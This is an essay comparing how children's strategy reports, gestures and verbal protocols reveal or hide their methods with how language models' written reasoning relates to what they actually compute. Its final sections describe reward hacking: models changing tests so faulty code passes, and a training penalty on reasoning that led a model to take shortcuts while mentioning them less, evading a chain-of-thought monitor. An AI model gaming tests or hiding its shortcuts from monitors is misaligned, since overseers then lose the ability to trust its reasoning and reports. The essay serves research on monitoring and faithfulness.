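Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to mental arithmetic, in which people recall practiced results from memory. But the written procedure treats 6+9 as a single step, so the model never had a longer method to give up. Probe results should also improve in any model that gets more sums right. The checkpoints show that the model learned the order of its steps before their contents, not that it stopped using the steps.

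### A procedure for noticing a change of strategy

Together, these studies suggest how to carry out a microgenetic study of a model's checkpoints. For 2×9−19, the record of a model that goes through Wang and colleagues' phases would look like this:

| Checkpoint | Written step | Answer | Answer after changing 18 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 18−19 | 96 | 31 |
| Middle | 18−19 | 96 | no clear preference |
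| Late | 18−19 | 96 | 96 |

Only the last column changes. A developer who kept just the written work would have no record of the change.

The checkpoints have to be close together around the transition. Wang and colleagues' five-layer model quickly began to follow its steps but stopped between 5,000 and 10,000 updates. Someone who saved a checkpoint every 10,000 updates could have concluded that it never followed them. Frequent checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of storage, so a developer might save a few, find two consecutive ones that behave differently, and repeat the training between them, saving more often. This would still miss a change that reverses between two checkpoints. Sudden drops in loss can help the developer decide where else to look.

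Researchers should give every checkpoint the same problems and score each problem separately, because an average can hide a mixture of strategies, as it did with children's solution times. Jin and colleagues identified 68 problems on which their model responded correctly to the edit at one checkpoint, but not at the next one or at the end of training. Wang and colleagues mainly report averages, so it isn't clear whether their models switched strategies on all problems at once.

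The problems also have to produce different answers depending on whether the model uses the written step. Multiplication by 0 is useless for an altered-step test because the answer is 0 whatever the other number is, while subtraction works well because changing one of the numbers changes the answer. Problems with many possible answers are better than problems with only two, because a model that guesses between two answers will often seem to follow or ignore the step by chance.

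Finally, the researcher needs a measure that doesn't rely on reading the steps, such as the altered-step test. Other options are probes and making the model answer immediately, but Kudo and colleagues showed that neither reveals whether the model uses its steps. The evidence is strongest if several of these measures change at the same checkpoints.

### What works on larger models

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) ran an altered-step test on 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. In each problem, four letters in four boxes changed places up to 24 times, and the model wrote down the arrangement after every swap. Xin changed one of the written arrangements and let the model continue.

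The smallest Qwen3 models reached the answer implied by the altered arrangement 16–18% of the time, and the largest 97–100%. Much of the difference arose because the small models lost track of the swaps. But even on problems where their own steps had been correct before the alteration, the smallest models followed it only 39–44% of the time.

In Xin's study, larger models relied more on their steps, whereas Wang and colleagues' deeper model stopped relying on them sooner. The difficulty of the tasks probably explains the difference. With four or more swaps, none of Xin's models did better than chance without writing, so they had no other strategy to switch to. A three-layer network, by contrast, can compute two arithmetic operations internally. Xin therefore recommends checking whether larger models begin to solve longer problems without written steps, because they may then rely on the steps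 less.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret on ordinary mathematics. Xin cites experiments in which larger models recovered better from errors that researchers had inserted into written solutions. If someone changes the result of 2×9 to 50, a capable model may notice the mistake and go back to 18. The test would then count the model as having ignored the step, even though it had read its written work carefully. Replacing a whole arrangement of boxes avoids most of this problem, since a model could restore the correct arrangement only by redoing every earlier swap.

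Xin also tried to follow the change over training with eight versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its checkpoints. Even the best version kept its steps correct up to the alteration on only 20% of problems, so the test couldn't show whether its reliance on them had changed. Easier problems, or stronger open models such as Olmo 3, might give a clearer result. Among the studies described here, the evidence for each part of the procedure is:

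| Part of the procedure | Very small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Altered-step test on a finished model | works (Wang and colleagues) | works up to 14 billion parameters (Xin) |
| Altered-step test across checkpoints | works (Wang and colleagues) | inconclusive up to 7 billion (Xin) |
| Separate scores for each problem across checkpoints | works for unwritten reasoning (Jin and colleagues) | not tested |
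| Internal measures across checkpoints | work for known methods (Nanda and colleagues) | not tested |

Wang and colleagues trained their models only to predict text and left reinforcement learning for future work, so their results can't show whether rewarding a model's answers, or its written steps, would make it more likely to skip the steps.

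## Equations: children whose gestures and words show different strategies

Researchers can compare what a language model writes with its internal activity. They can't do this with children, but children often gesture while they explain how they solved a problem, and their gestures sometimes show a different strategy from their words. Psychologists have studied this mostly with equations such as

*3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5*

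The right answer is 7, which makes both sides equal 12. According to Chesney, McNeil and colleagues (2014), nearly 80% of American children aged 7 to 11 get such problems wrong. Many add every number and answer 17, or add only the numbers before the equals sign and answer 12.

### How researchers read the gestures

Alibali, McNeil and Perrott (1998), in *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?*, list the words and gestures that go with each strategy:

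| Strategy | Answer | What the child describes | Where the child points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all the numbers | 17 | adding 3, 4, 5 and 5 | 3, 4, left 5, right 5, answer |
| Add up to the equals sign | 12 | adding 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4, left 5, answer |
| Group | 7 | adding 3 and 4 | 3, 4, answer |
| Make the sides equal | 7 | both sides coming to 12 | 3, 4, left 5 with one hand, then right 5 and answer with the other |

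An explanation is a mismatch if its words and gestures show different strategies. For example, a child may say "I added 3 plus 4 plus 5" while pointing to all four numbers. The words describe the strategy that gives 12, but the gestures show the one that gives 17.

In the main studies, researchers coded the gestures with the sound off and the words with the picture off, so neither could influence how they interpreted the other. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) note that observers interpret such gestures reliably. But pointing is less specific than speech. A child who points to all four numbers may have thought of adding them, or may only be showing that they are there.

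### Mismatches and learning from a lesson

In 1988, Michelle Perry, Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow gave six of these problems to 37 children aged 9 and 10, who got all of them wrong and explained each answer. The children had a lesson on the principle that the two sides must be equal. They then took a test of similar problems and a harder one with multiplication, to see whether they could apply the principle to something new.

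Thirteen of the children (35%) had produced mismatches in at least half of their explanations. Of these, 62% passed the harder test, compared with 25% of the others. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) adds that mismatches still helped to predict success when the researchers controlled for age, school grade and mathematical ability.

The result depends on how the researchers count explanations without gestures. In *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (1992), Perry and colleagues counted them in two ways, shown in the first and last rows below. Fourteen children passed under either count, so none of the seven who never gestured can have passed, which makes it possible to work out the middle row:

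| Explanations and children counted | Passed, at least half mismatches | Passed, fewer mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| All explanations, all 37 children | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| All explanations, only the 30 children who gestured | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| Only explanations with gestures | 9 of 17 (53%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

Only the difference in the first row is too large to explain easily by chance. Perry and colleagues defend that way of counting because a child who explains without gesturing expresses only one idea, as does a child whose words and gestures match. This is reasonable, but it means part of what predicted learning was whether children gestured at all.

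Perry and colleagues published the recount in reply to a 1991 study by Stone, Webb and Mahootian, in which 15-year-olds investigated what makes a rod bend. Mismatches were common in that study but did not predict who would learn. Stone and colleagues had left out explanations without gestures, and Perry and colleagues also suspected that the training had been too narrow. In their own research, when they taught children a procedure for solving the equations instead of the principle, children with many mismatches learned no more than the others, and hardly anyone passed the harder test.

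Mismatches therefore seem to predict some kinds of learning, but the evidence from equations is weaker than the figures of 62% and 25% suggest. In 1986, Church and Goldin-Meadow found a similar pattern with a different task. They asked children aged 5 to 8 whether pouring water into a dish of a different shape changes the amount, and those with many mismatches improved more after instruction.

### Correct strategies that appear only in gestures

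Alibali and Goldin-Meadow followed another group of fourth graders through a series of lessons on equations. Before the lessons, 58 of the 63 children gestured, and 35 of those 58 often produced mismatches. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues report that 34 of the 58 expressed a correct strategy at least once. Twenty-six did so only in gestures, eight in both gestures and words, and none only in words.

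As the children learned, they typically went from a wrong strategy in both words and gestures, through a period of mismatches, to a correct strategy in both. Some instead went back to a single wrong strategy.

Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1993), in *Modelling Learning Using Evidence from Speech and Gesture*, asked whether words and gestures draw on the same set of strategies. In their preferred model, they do, but the child can express some of the strategies only in gestures. The child picks one strategy from the set and, if there are no words for it, describes another in speech. This gives

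*chance of a match = strategies expressed in both ways / all strategies*

Suppose a child expresses two strategies in both words and gestures and a third only in gestures. The chance of a match is 2/3, so four of the child's six explanations should match. If words and gestures instead drew on separate sets, the child would pick one of three strategies to gesture and one of two to say. The chance that both picks are the same is

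*(1/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3*

and only two of the six explanations should match. For the 58 children, the models predicted:

| | Children with mostly matches | Children with many mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| One shared set | 20 | 38 |
| Two separate sets | 10 | 48 |
| Observed | 23 | 35 |

The shared set fits much better. The test is partly circular, because the researchers counted each child's strategies from the same six explanations they then predicted. Both models had this advantage, but only the shared set fitted.

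### Telling children to gesture

*Making children gesture brings out implicit knowledge and leads to learning* (Broaders, Cook and colleagues, 2007) tested whether gestures affect learning or only reflect what a child is ready to learn. The researchers told some children to move their hands while explaining their answers. These children's gestures showed new strategies, although their answers were still wrong. After a lesson, they solved more problems than children who had been told to keep their hands still. The British Psychological Society puts the average advantage at 1.5 problems, though other accounts differ. Comparing these two groups can't show whether gesturing helped learning or keeping still hindered it.

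In later experiments, researchers gave children a particular gesture to copy. In 2008, Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow found that children who copied a gesture for making the two sides equal remembered more of a lesson than children who only repeated a sentence about it. Byrd, McNeil and colleagues (2014), in *Gesturing May Not Always Make Learning Last*, tried this again with 70 children and found the opposite. One group repeated the sentence, another also copied the gesture, and a third repeated the sentence while moving their eyes across the equation as they would when gesturing. All three groups did about equally well right after the lesson, but four weeks later the group that gestured remembered less than the other two.

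The gesturing group also followed its instructions less closely. It scored 4.9 out of 9 for copying the gesture correctly, while the other groups scored about 8 on their own tasks. But within the gesturing group, children who copied the gesture more accurately did not remember reliably more. Byrd and colleagues did not repeat the 2007 experiment, in which children made up their own gestures, so their result doesn't refute that experiment, but it makes any general claim that gesturing improves learning harder to defend.

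Gestures that children only watch have mixed effects too. In *How Prior Knowledge, Gesture Instruction, and Interference After Instruction Interact to Influence Learning* (Cook, Wernette and colleagues, 2024), 402 second and third graders watched video lessons with or without gestures. Whether the gestures helped a child depended partly on the strategies the child had used before the lesson.

### Knowledge without words, or information without use

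Goldin-Meadow and colleagues think a mismatch reveals knowledge that the child cannot yet put into words. In support, they describe an experiment in which children rated possible answers to an equation from 1 (definitely not acceptable) to 4 (definitely acceptable). Nine of the children had some strategies that they expressed only in gestures. On average, they gave these ratings:

| How the child had expressed the strategy behind the answer | Rating |
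|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.41 |
| Only in gestures | 2.01 |
| In both gestures and words | 3.09 |

The children were more open to answers that fitted their gestures than to answers from strategies they had never shown. But they still leaned toward rejecting the answers that fitted their gestures, since a rating of 2 meant "maybe not".

Alibali and colleagues suggest that such gestures show what a child has noticed about a problem but not used to solve it. A child who says "3 plus 4 plus 5" and also points to the second 5 has noticed that number but left it out of the calculation.

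An experiment with 51 fourth graders tested whether noticing more in an equation would change their gestures. The children had each gotten all six problems wrong on a first test, and they then worked on four more. One group saw ordinary equations, another saw the equals sign in red, and a third saw the red sign and was told "Make sure you notice where the equal sign is in the problem." None of the children were told whether their answers were right.

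On the next test, the third group produced slightly more mismatches than before, while the other two produced fewer. Children in the third group were also more likely to show new strategies only in gesture, but no more likely to describe new strategies in words. Almost all the new strategies were wrong. This fits the idea that the children had noticed something they didn't yet know how to use. But the researchers did not measure what the children noticed, and the effect on mismatches had disappeared four weeks later.

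A 1976 study by Siegler supports the same conclusion. Five- and eight-year-olds predicted which side of a balance scale would go down, and many in both groups based their predictions only on the weights. But the eight-year-olds' head movements suggested that they had also noticed how far each weight was from the middle, and a separate test confirmed this. The eight-year-olds were also more likely to learn a better rule from instruction.

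On both readings, the strategies children show only in gestures do not seem to determine their answers, which is the point that matters most for judging a strategy report. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues accept this, and in one of their studies, children with many mismatches showed correct strategies in their gestures but solved virtually none of the problems. The child who says "3 plus 4 plus 5" and answers 12 has probably described the strategy correctly, even while pointing to something else. By contrast, the second graders who left the shortcut on 18+5−5 out of their reports had used it to solve the problem.

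The readings differ on whether the child has a whole strategy or only some of the information needed for one. The ratings could fit either reading, because a child who had merely noticed the second 5 might also find 17 a little more acceptable. Pointing to 3 and 4 counts as a correct strategy, but a child who started to point at everything and stopped early could make the same gesture. The second reading requires fewer assumptions and explains why the gestures changed when researchers drew attention to the equals sign.

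Information can be active even if it doesn't determine the answer. In another experiment, children tried to remember a list of words while solving equations. Children whose gestures and words often showed different strategies remembered fewer words than the others, although both groups got nearly every equation wrong. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues conclude that these children were considering two strategies at once, but the children may also have found the equations harder for some other reason.

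### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

A probe that reads a number from a language model's internal activity gives the same kind of evidence as a child's pointing. It shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model used it to reach the answer. For example, researchers have found information about carries inside Olmo 3, but this alone doesn't show that the model adds by carrying.

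To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answer, as Kudo and colleagues did with Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose a small model answers 12 to 3+4+5=__+5, and a probe can read the second 5 from its activity. A researcher could alter the activity so that the probe reads 6 instead. Each strategy predicts a different result:

| Strategy | Original answer | Answer if the second 5 becomes 6 |
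|---|---|---|
| Add all the numbers | 17 | 18 |
| Add up to the equals sign | 12 | 12 |
| Make the sides equal | 7 | 6 |

If the model still answers 12, it probably registered the second 5 without using it. But the answer might also stay the same because the change didn't work, for instance if the model could reread the original number in the question. The researcher can check by making the same change and asking the model for the last number in the equation. If it answers 6 but still gives 12 for the problem, the evidence that it didn't use the number is much stronger.

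Unused information may still be worth recording at each checkpoint. Many of the children who learned from a lesson had first shown two strategies at once, and Nanda and colleagues' network developed its rotation method long before its accuracy on new sums improved. Nobody has shown that unused information in a large model predicts what it will learn next, but researchers could test this by probing early checkpoints and comparing what they find with the strategies the model uses later.

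## Instructions that change which strategies people report

The strategies people report also depend on how researchers ask. In 2001, Kirk and Ashcraft had adults solve simple arithmetic problems under different instructions. One version favored remembering the answer, one favored other strategies such as counting, and one was neutral. Another group worked silently and gave no reports. According to Metcalfe's *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults* (2010), the experiment showed that adults' strategy reports are very sensitive to biased instructions.

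Kirk and Ashcraft tested the method used in the 1996 study by LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz, which had challenged the view that adults remember the answers to nearly all simple sums. According to Thevenot and colleagues, 81% of the adults in that study reported using at least two different methods. The adults reported working out the answer on about 46% of problems with sums above 10, excluding ties such as 8+8.

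Kirk and Ashcraft had three concerns about these reports. Suppose a student simply remembers that 7+8 is 15:

| Concern | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | remembering is too automatic to observe, so the student wrongly reports a calculation |
| Reactivity | the student expects to explain the answer, so actually works out 7+7+1 |
| Demand | the student remembers the answer but reports a calculation because the researcher seems to want one |

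In the second case, the report is accurate, but being asked changed how the student solved the problem. In the other two, the student adds as usual and the report is wrong.

### Did people add differently?

Solution times can help to show whether biased instructions changed how people added or only what they reported. Suppose remembering takes 800 milliseconds and working out the answer takes 1,300. People told to expect remembering report it on 90% of problems, and people told to expect other strategies report it on 60%. If the reports are accurate, the second group should be slower on average. If instead both groups really remembered 75% of the answers, the average times should be the same, but some trials would be in the wrong category:

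| Average time (made-up example) | Instructions favor remembering | Instructions favor other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategies changed with the reports** | | |
| All problems | 850 ms | 1,000 ms |
| Reported as remembered | 800 ms | 800 ms |
| Reported as worked out | 1,300 ms | 1,300 ms |
| **Only the reports changed** | | |
| All problems | 925 ms | 925 ms |
| Reported as remembered | 883 ms | 800 ms |
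| Reported as worked out | 1,300 ms | 1,113 ms |

The silent group helps detect reactivity. If even people with neutral instructions take longer than people who never report, asking them to report has probably affected how they work.

A change in people's reports does not establish whether the instructions also changed how they added. Either possibility is a problem for anyone who wants to know how adults normally add. If only the reports changed, at least one group's reports were inaccurate. If the strategies changed too, the reports might all be accurate, but they would describe how people add after a particular set of instructions.

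Average times can also hide a change of strategy. Metcalfe separated solution times into the main body of ordinary responses and a tail of slow ones. Earlier research had found that working out an answer mostly lengthens the tail. For larger single-digit sums, the results were:

| | Average time | Main body | Slow tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum shown in digits | 571 ms | 442 ms | 132 ms |
| Sum heard aloud | 569 ms | 406 ms | 166 ms |

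The average solution times are almost identical, but people who heard the sums had faster typical responses and a longer tail of slow ones. Metcalfe concluded that hearing a sum makes people more likely to work it out. A study of instructions should therefore compare the full distribution of solution times, since instructions could cause a similar shift without changing the average.

People's reports can also change because of how a problem looks, which isn't necessarily bias. Adults report calculating more often when a problem is written as "six + seven" than as 6+7. In another of Metcalfe's experiments, people practiced some problems written in words, then reported remembering more of the answers when they solved new problems made from the same words. Perhaps an unfamiliar-looking problem discourages people from trying to remember the answer. A useful strategy report should reflect such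 differences between problems, but not the researcher's expectations.

Kirk and Ashcraft called for "great care" in collecting reports, and for better ways to find out how often adults use strategies other than remembering the answer. They did not conclude that researchers should stop using reports.

### LeFevre's reply

In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) had 64 adults solve single-digit multiplication problems, sometimes telling them to be fast and sometimes telling them to be accurate. Half also described how they had solved the problems.

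Giving reports did not affect the performance of adults with average or high arithmetic fluency, but it made those with low fluency slower and more accurate. The low-fluency adults also responded more strongly than the others to the instructions about speed and accuracy, but only when they had to give reports.

Asking the less fluent adults for a report therefore changed more than what they said. They may have started to calculate answers they would otherwise have remembered, or used the same methods more carefully. The result is a partial defense of LeFevre's method, because it suggests that reactivity is mainly a problem for this group. But the evidence that the other two fluency groups were unaffected is weak. Dividing the 64 adults by fluency and by whether they gave reports would leave only about 11 in each subgroup if the subgroups were equal in size, so the study could easily have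 missed a small effect.

Thevenot and colleagues add that fluent adults might have changed strategies without changing their response times, because a fast answer can come from either memory or a quick calculation. Smith-Chant and LeFevre compared people who gave reports with people who didn't, whereas Kirk and Ashcraft also varied which strategies the instructions favored. So fluent adults could be unaffected by having to report and still be influenced by a hint about what to say.

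The operand-recognition test, which does not rely on reports, suggested that adults work out at least some single-digit sums of 12 or more. Biased instructions are therefore unlikely to account for all the calculation that LeFevre's adults reported. In a second experiment by Thevenot and colleagues, however, highly skilled adults seemed to remember the answers to the same sums.

Metcalfe doubts that the recognition test can replace reports. Reports, brain imaging and studies of brain injuries all suggest that adults calculate more often in simple addition than in simple multiplication. Yet in two experiments, people recognized the numbers equally well after either operation. The test apparently missed this difference, though it may still detect large ones.

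Reports can also be useful predictors even if some are inaccurate. In *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic* (Tschentscher and Hauk, 2015), adults said after each problem whether they had known the answer or how many steps they had taken. For addition and multiplication, these ratings predicted solution times at least as well as the size of the numbers did. But people might have judged the number of steps partly by how long a problem felt, in which case the ratings would predict times even if people didn't remember the steps.

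Tschentscher and Hauk excluded two of their 21 participants because they never reported knowing an answer, although their solution times were normal. The researchers thought these two had not followed the instructions for the rating scale. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of how useful the ratings can be, but it makes the ratings look more dependable than they were across all 21 participants. The two excluded participants also show that people with ordinary solution times can give reports very different from everyone else's.

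### Children who explain their subtraction

In children, simply asking for a report seems to do less harm. Robinson (2001), in *The validity of verbal reports in children's subtraction*, gave simple subtraction problems to children in grades 1, 3 and 5. Some gave no reports, some explained each answer afterwards and some explained while working. The reports were accurate, and giving them had little effect on the children's performance.

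This is consistent with the results for adults. Children usually have to work out subtraction problems, and a child who solves 9−3 by counting "8, 7, 6" has words and numbers to report, while an adult who remembers that 7+8 is 15 has only the answer. Robinson's instructions also didn't favor any strategy, so the results suggest that neutral questions are fairly safe, but not that children would resist a leading one.

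*Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic* (2008) compared children's reports with what an observer saw as 39 typically achieving and 20 low-achieving second and third graders solved simple addition problems. Agreement between child and observer was 0.948, where 1 is perfect. It was high even among the low achievers, so these children could describe their strategies although they struggled with arithmetic. However, an observer can't check very well whether a child silently remembered an answer, and the agreement doesn't show whether the children would have used the same strategies if nobody had asked about them.

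In 1992, Cooney and Ladd examined how different ways of asking for reports influence children's mental arithmetic, and later researchers cite them among those who questioned the method. Smith-Chant and LeFevre's results with adults suggest one reason for continued caution. Fluency varies widely within a school class, so an average over the class could hide an effect on its least fluent members.

### Pressure from parents, teachers and classmates

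Children may also choose a strategy, or claim to have used one, because of what other people think of it. *On Girls, Boys and Mathematics* (Los Angeles Times, 1997) describes a study in which Martha Carr and Donna Jessup filmed 58 first graders solving ten addition and ten subtraction problems. By January, girls were more likely to count on their fingers or with beans, while boys were more likely to rely on memory. Boys tended to use memory increasingly, even when it didn't give them the right answers.

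That last finding suggests that some boys preferred remembering for reasons other than success, perhaps to look clever or fast. But a wrong answer given without visible counting could come from memory, a guess or a silent count that went wrong, and a boy who thinks remembering is more impressive might describe all three as remembering. The girls' finger-counting is easier to verify because it is visible on film.

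The difference appeared whether children worked alone or in groups. If boys had avoided counting only to impress their classmates, they should have counted more when alone. They could still have been trying to impress the researcher, or have kept up a habit they acquired in class.

Carr, Jessup and Fuller (1999), in *Gender Differences in First-Grade Mathematics Strategy Use*, found the same difference, this time among correct answers. They asked the children how they thought their parents and teachers felt about various strategies, and asked the adults what they taught. Carr, Barned and Otumfuor (2016), in *Peers Influence Mathematics Strategy Use in Early Elementary School*, looked at same-sex friends and at children's performance goals, which broadly concern appearing able to others.

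Studies like these can show whether children's strategies correlate with other people's attitudes, but they can't easily separate cause from effect, because a teacher might encourage remembering in a child who already remembers many answers. To test for pressure directly, a researcher could tell some children, chosen at random, that clever children remember, and tell the others that careful children count. Difficult problems would be especially informative. If children in the first group said they had remembered the answers but their lips or fingers still moved, the instructions would have changed their reports more than their strategies.

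### Which reports should be accurate and harmless?

Ericsson and Simon offer a general explanation of why some reports work better than others. They distinguish three levels of putting thoughts into words:

| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | says words already in mind | counting "6, 7, 8, 9" aloud |
| 2 | translates a thought into words | describing a mental picture of six dots |
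| 3 | selects, explains or infers | saying why they chose to count |

A person who thinks aloud at the first level does little extra work. Ericsson and Simon expect reactivity and inaccurate reports mainly at the third level.

By this reasoning, a question such as "Did you remember the answer or work it out?" can be hard to answer. Someone who solved 4+9 by adding 10 and subtracting 1 can recall reaching 14, but someone who remembered 13 has no steps to recall and has to judge that there weren't any. A fast calculation may feel much like remembering, which is one reason the dispute over whether adults count to solve 3+2 has been hard to settle. If people are unsure, a hint in the instructions may well determine their answer.

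The theory therefore explains why adults' reports on simple sums are easy to influence and why the children in Robinson's study, who had more steps to describe, reported accurately. It also suggests that researchers should ask people to describe their steps instead of choosing from a list of categories. This would reduce guessing, but people could still invent steps, since most adults know enough arithmetic to make up a plausible calculation.

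Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested the theory's claim that proper reports are harmless. Twenty-four students did four kinds of task, and the researchers compared the accuracy of those who thought aloud with that of those who worked silently:

| Task | Expected effect of thinking aloud on accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GORRI into a word | none | no reliable change |
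| Choose the better of two gambles | none | 20 percentage points higher |
| Add three three-digit numbers | possibly lower, because the task already fills memory | 14 percentage points lower |
| Complete a visual pattern | possible change, because images have to be put into words | no reliable change |

Only the first two predictions were firm, and the one about gambles failed. A typical choice was between a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The average payoffs are close, about $2.21 and $2.32, so a rough estimate can easily go wrong. Speaking may have encouraged students to multiply instead of guessing, although the researchers had asked them only to say what they were thinking.

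The addition result fits the theory, but it doesn't apply directly to sums like 3+6. The students had to add the columns from right to left without looking back and remember the digits they had already found. Speaking could interfere with that task much more than with a single short count.

Some of the differences could also be due to which students were in which group, because each student did each task in only one condition and each figure for thinking aloud or working silently came from six students. Accuracy also differed reliably from the silent group's in some conditions where students reported only after answering, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Expecting to report may have affected tasks differently, but chance differences between small groups could produce the same mixture.

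Russo and colleagues also found that reports given afterwards left out or invented a substantial amount in all four tasks. This looks worse than Robinson's result, but adding three three-digit numbers takes many more steps than a simple subtraction. The researchers also judged the later reports against what students said while thinking aloud, which is an imperfect standard if thinking aloud changes how people work. They recommend checking the validity of reports in each task instead of relying on a theory to guarantee it.

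Smith-Chant and LeFevre's result is harder to classify. If people reported only after they answered, the effect must have come from expecting to report. Ericsson and Simon recognized that performance may depend on how much people try to memorize while they work. Someone who expects to explain 7×8 might pay more attention to each step, and a less fluent person has more steps to keep track of. This would explain the slower answers, and perhaps the greater accuracy, but nobody has shown that it was the reason.

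### Instructions and rewards

A similar experiment with a language model could separate a hint's effect on the report from its effect on the calculation. A researcher would let the model answer 36+59, copy the conversation several times, and ask about the method differently in each copy. One question could suggest remembering, another could suggest carrying the 1, and a third could be neutral. Every copy already contains the answer, so any difference would be in the report. The researcher could then put the same hints before the sum and check whether the internal calculation also changed.

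The first part is harder to do with people, who soon learn what the next question will be. A researcher could come close by giving each person only one sum and mentioning reports only after the answer. If biased wording still changed what people said, it couldn't have changed the strategy they used, because they would already have solved the sum.

Instructions are a much weaker influence than training. Kirk and Ashcraft gave people a reason to prefer certain reports, but people could ignore it and presumably returned to their usual habits afterwards. Training rewards or penalizes a model's output over thousands of attempts and changes its internal connections, so the effects can last after the rewards or penalties stop. Developers therefore can't use these experiments to predict how large an effect penalizing a model's written reasoning will have. But they can make the same comparison, checking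 separately whether the model has stopped using a method or only stopped mentioning it.

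## A training penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which developers meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. By the end of the run, the model still took shortcuts but wrote about them much less often, and it left a larger share of the ones it took unmentioned. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

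In this section, a shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. The second graders' shortcut on 18+5−5 was good arithmetic, but a model that takes this kind of shortcut gets the reward without doing the work.

### What Google's percentages measure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. The three main figures each have a different base:

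| What Google measured | Change during training | Base of the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts | fell by 61% | how often they appeared at the start |
| Shortcuts the model did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% | all shortcuts taken at that point |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% | how often they appeared at the start |

If the 61% were a fall in the number of openly discussed shortcuts, the penalty would have worked fairly well. If the model took 10,000 shortcuts at the start and openly discussed 8,880 of them, a 61% fall in openly discussed shortcuts would leave 3,463. If these made up 63.6% of all shortcuts at the end, the total would be about 5,445, a fall of about 46%.

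But the 61% refers to words, and a model can discuss a shortcut in fewer words without taking fewer shortcuts. The only figure about the solutions themselves went up. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the result would look very different:

| | Start | End, if openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61% | End, if all shortcuts rose by 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 8,880 | 3,463 | 8,014 |
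| Not mentioned | 1,120 | 1,982 | 4,586 |
| All shortcuts | 10,000 | 5,445 | 12,600 |

In the last column, the model mentions only about 10% fewer shortcuts than before but takes four times as many without mentioning them. This column is also a guess, because a solution can have features associated with shortcuts without being a shortcut.

The figures therefore do not show that the model took fewer shortcuts, and the most direct evidence suggests that it took more. Nor do they show that the penalty caused an increase, since models often take more shortcuts as training goes on. The penalty's effect on the text is clearer, because in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout. To learn how the penalty affected behavior, Google would also have to compare the shortcuts taken in the two runs. Kirk and Ashcraft's biased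 instructions raised the same problem, because a change in people's reports did not show whether they had changed how they added.

### Why a penalty on text can reward silence

A simple formula shows how this can happen:

*reward = task reward − penalty (only if the text mentions a shortcut)*

Suppose a model that works honestly on a coding task succeeds 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes the tests. Passing earns 1, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.8:

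| What the model does | Average task reward | Penalty | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model can avoid the penalty by working honestly or by using the shortcut without mentioning it, but only the second option preserves the gain from the shortcut. A larger penalty would not help, because it would lower the 0.2 total without changing the other two.

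The penalty can still improve the model's conduct for a while. In training like that of R1-Zero, an attempt becomes more likely if it scores above the average of its group. The next table gives the average difference from the group mean for each kind of attempt, without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Group of 16 attempts | Honest | Shortcut, mentioned | Shortcut, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
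| 8 honest, 7 mentioned, 1 not mentioned; no penalty | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| The same attempts with the penalty | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.65 |
| Later: 12 honest, 4 not mentioned; with the penalty | −0.15 | none left | +0.45 |

Without the penalty, training favors shortcuts over honest work. With it, honest attempts at first score slightly above average, because shortcuts the model discusses openly score so badly. Once those shortcuts have disappeared, honest attempts are compared only with shortcuts the model doesn't mention, and training begins to discourage honest work. A developer who stopped training in the early phase might conclude that the penalty had worked.

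The outcome depends on whether the model can take the shortcut without writing about it, and on what the developer penalizes. If a silent shortcut succeeded only 30% of the time, because the model needed to plan it in writing, it would earn 0.3 on average, and honest work would earn the most. A penalty of 0.8 for taking the shortcut, whether or not the model mentions it, would reduce the reward for both kinds of shortcut to 0.2. But the developer would have to detect the shortcut in the model's actions, which is often much harder than reading its reasoning.

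### The earlier experiment at OpenAI

OpenAI researchers had tested such a penalty deliberately in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained models to repair small programs until a set of tests passed. They told the models to leave the tests alone, but the models could still change them. To identify cheating without reading the reasoning, the researchers undid any changes to the tests and checked whether the repaired program still passed.

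One model received a reward for passing the tests. Another received it only if it passed and a monitor detected no sign of cheating in its chain of thought. The monitor was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was given the reasoning but not the actions of the model being trained. In the formula, detected cheating amounts to a penalty that cancels the whole task reward.

| | Reward for passing only | Reward for passing and satisfying the monitor |
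|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | fewer | more |
| Cheating | more | less, but still common |
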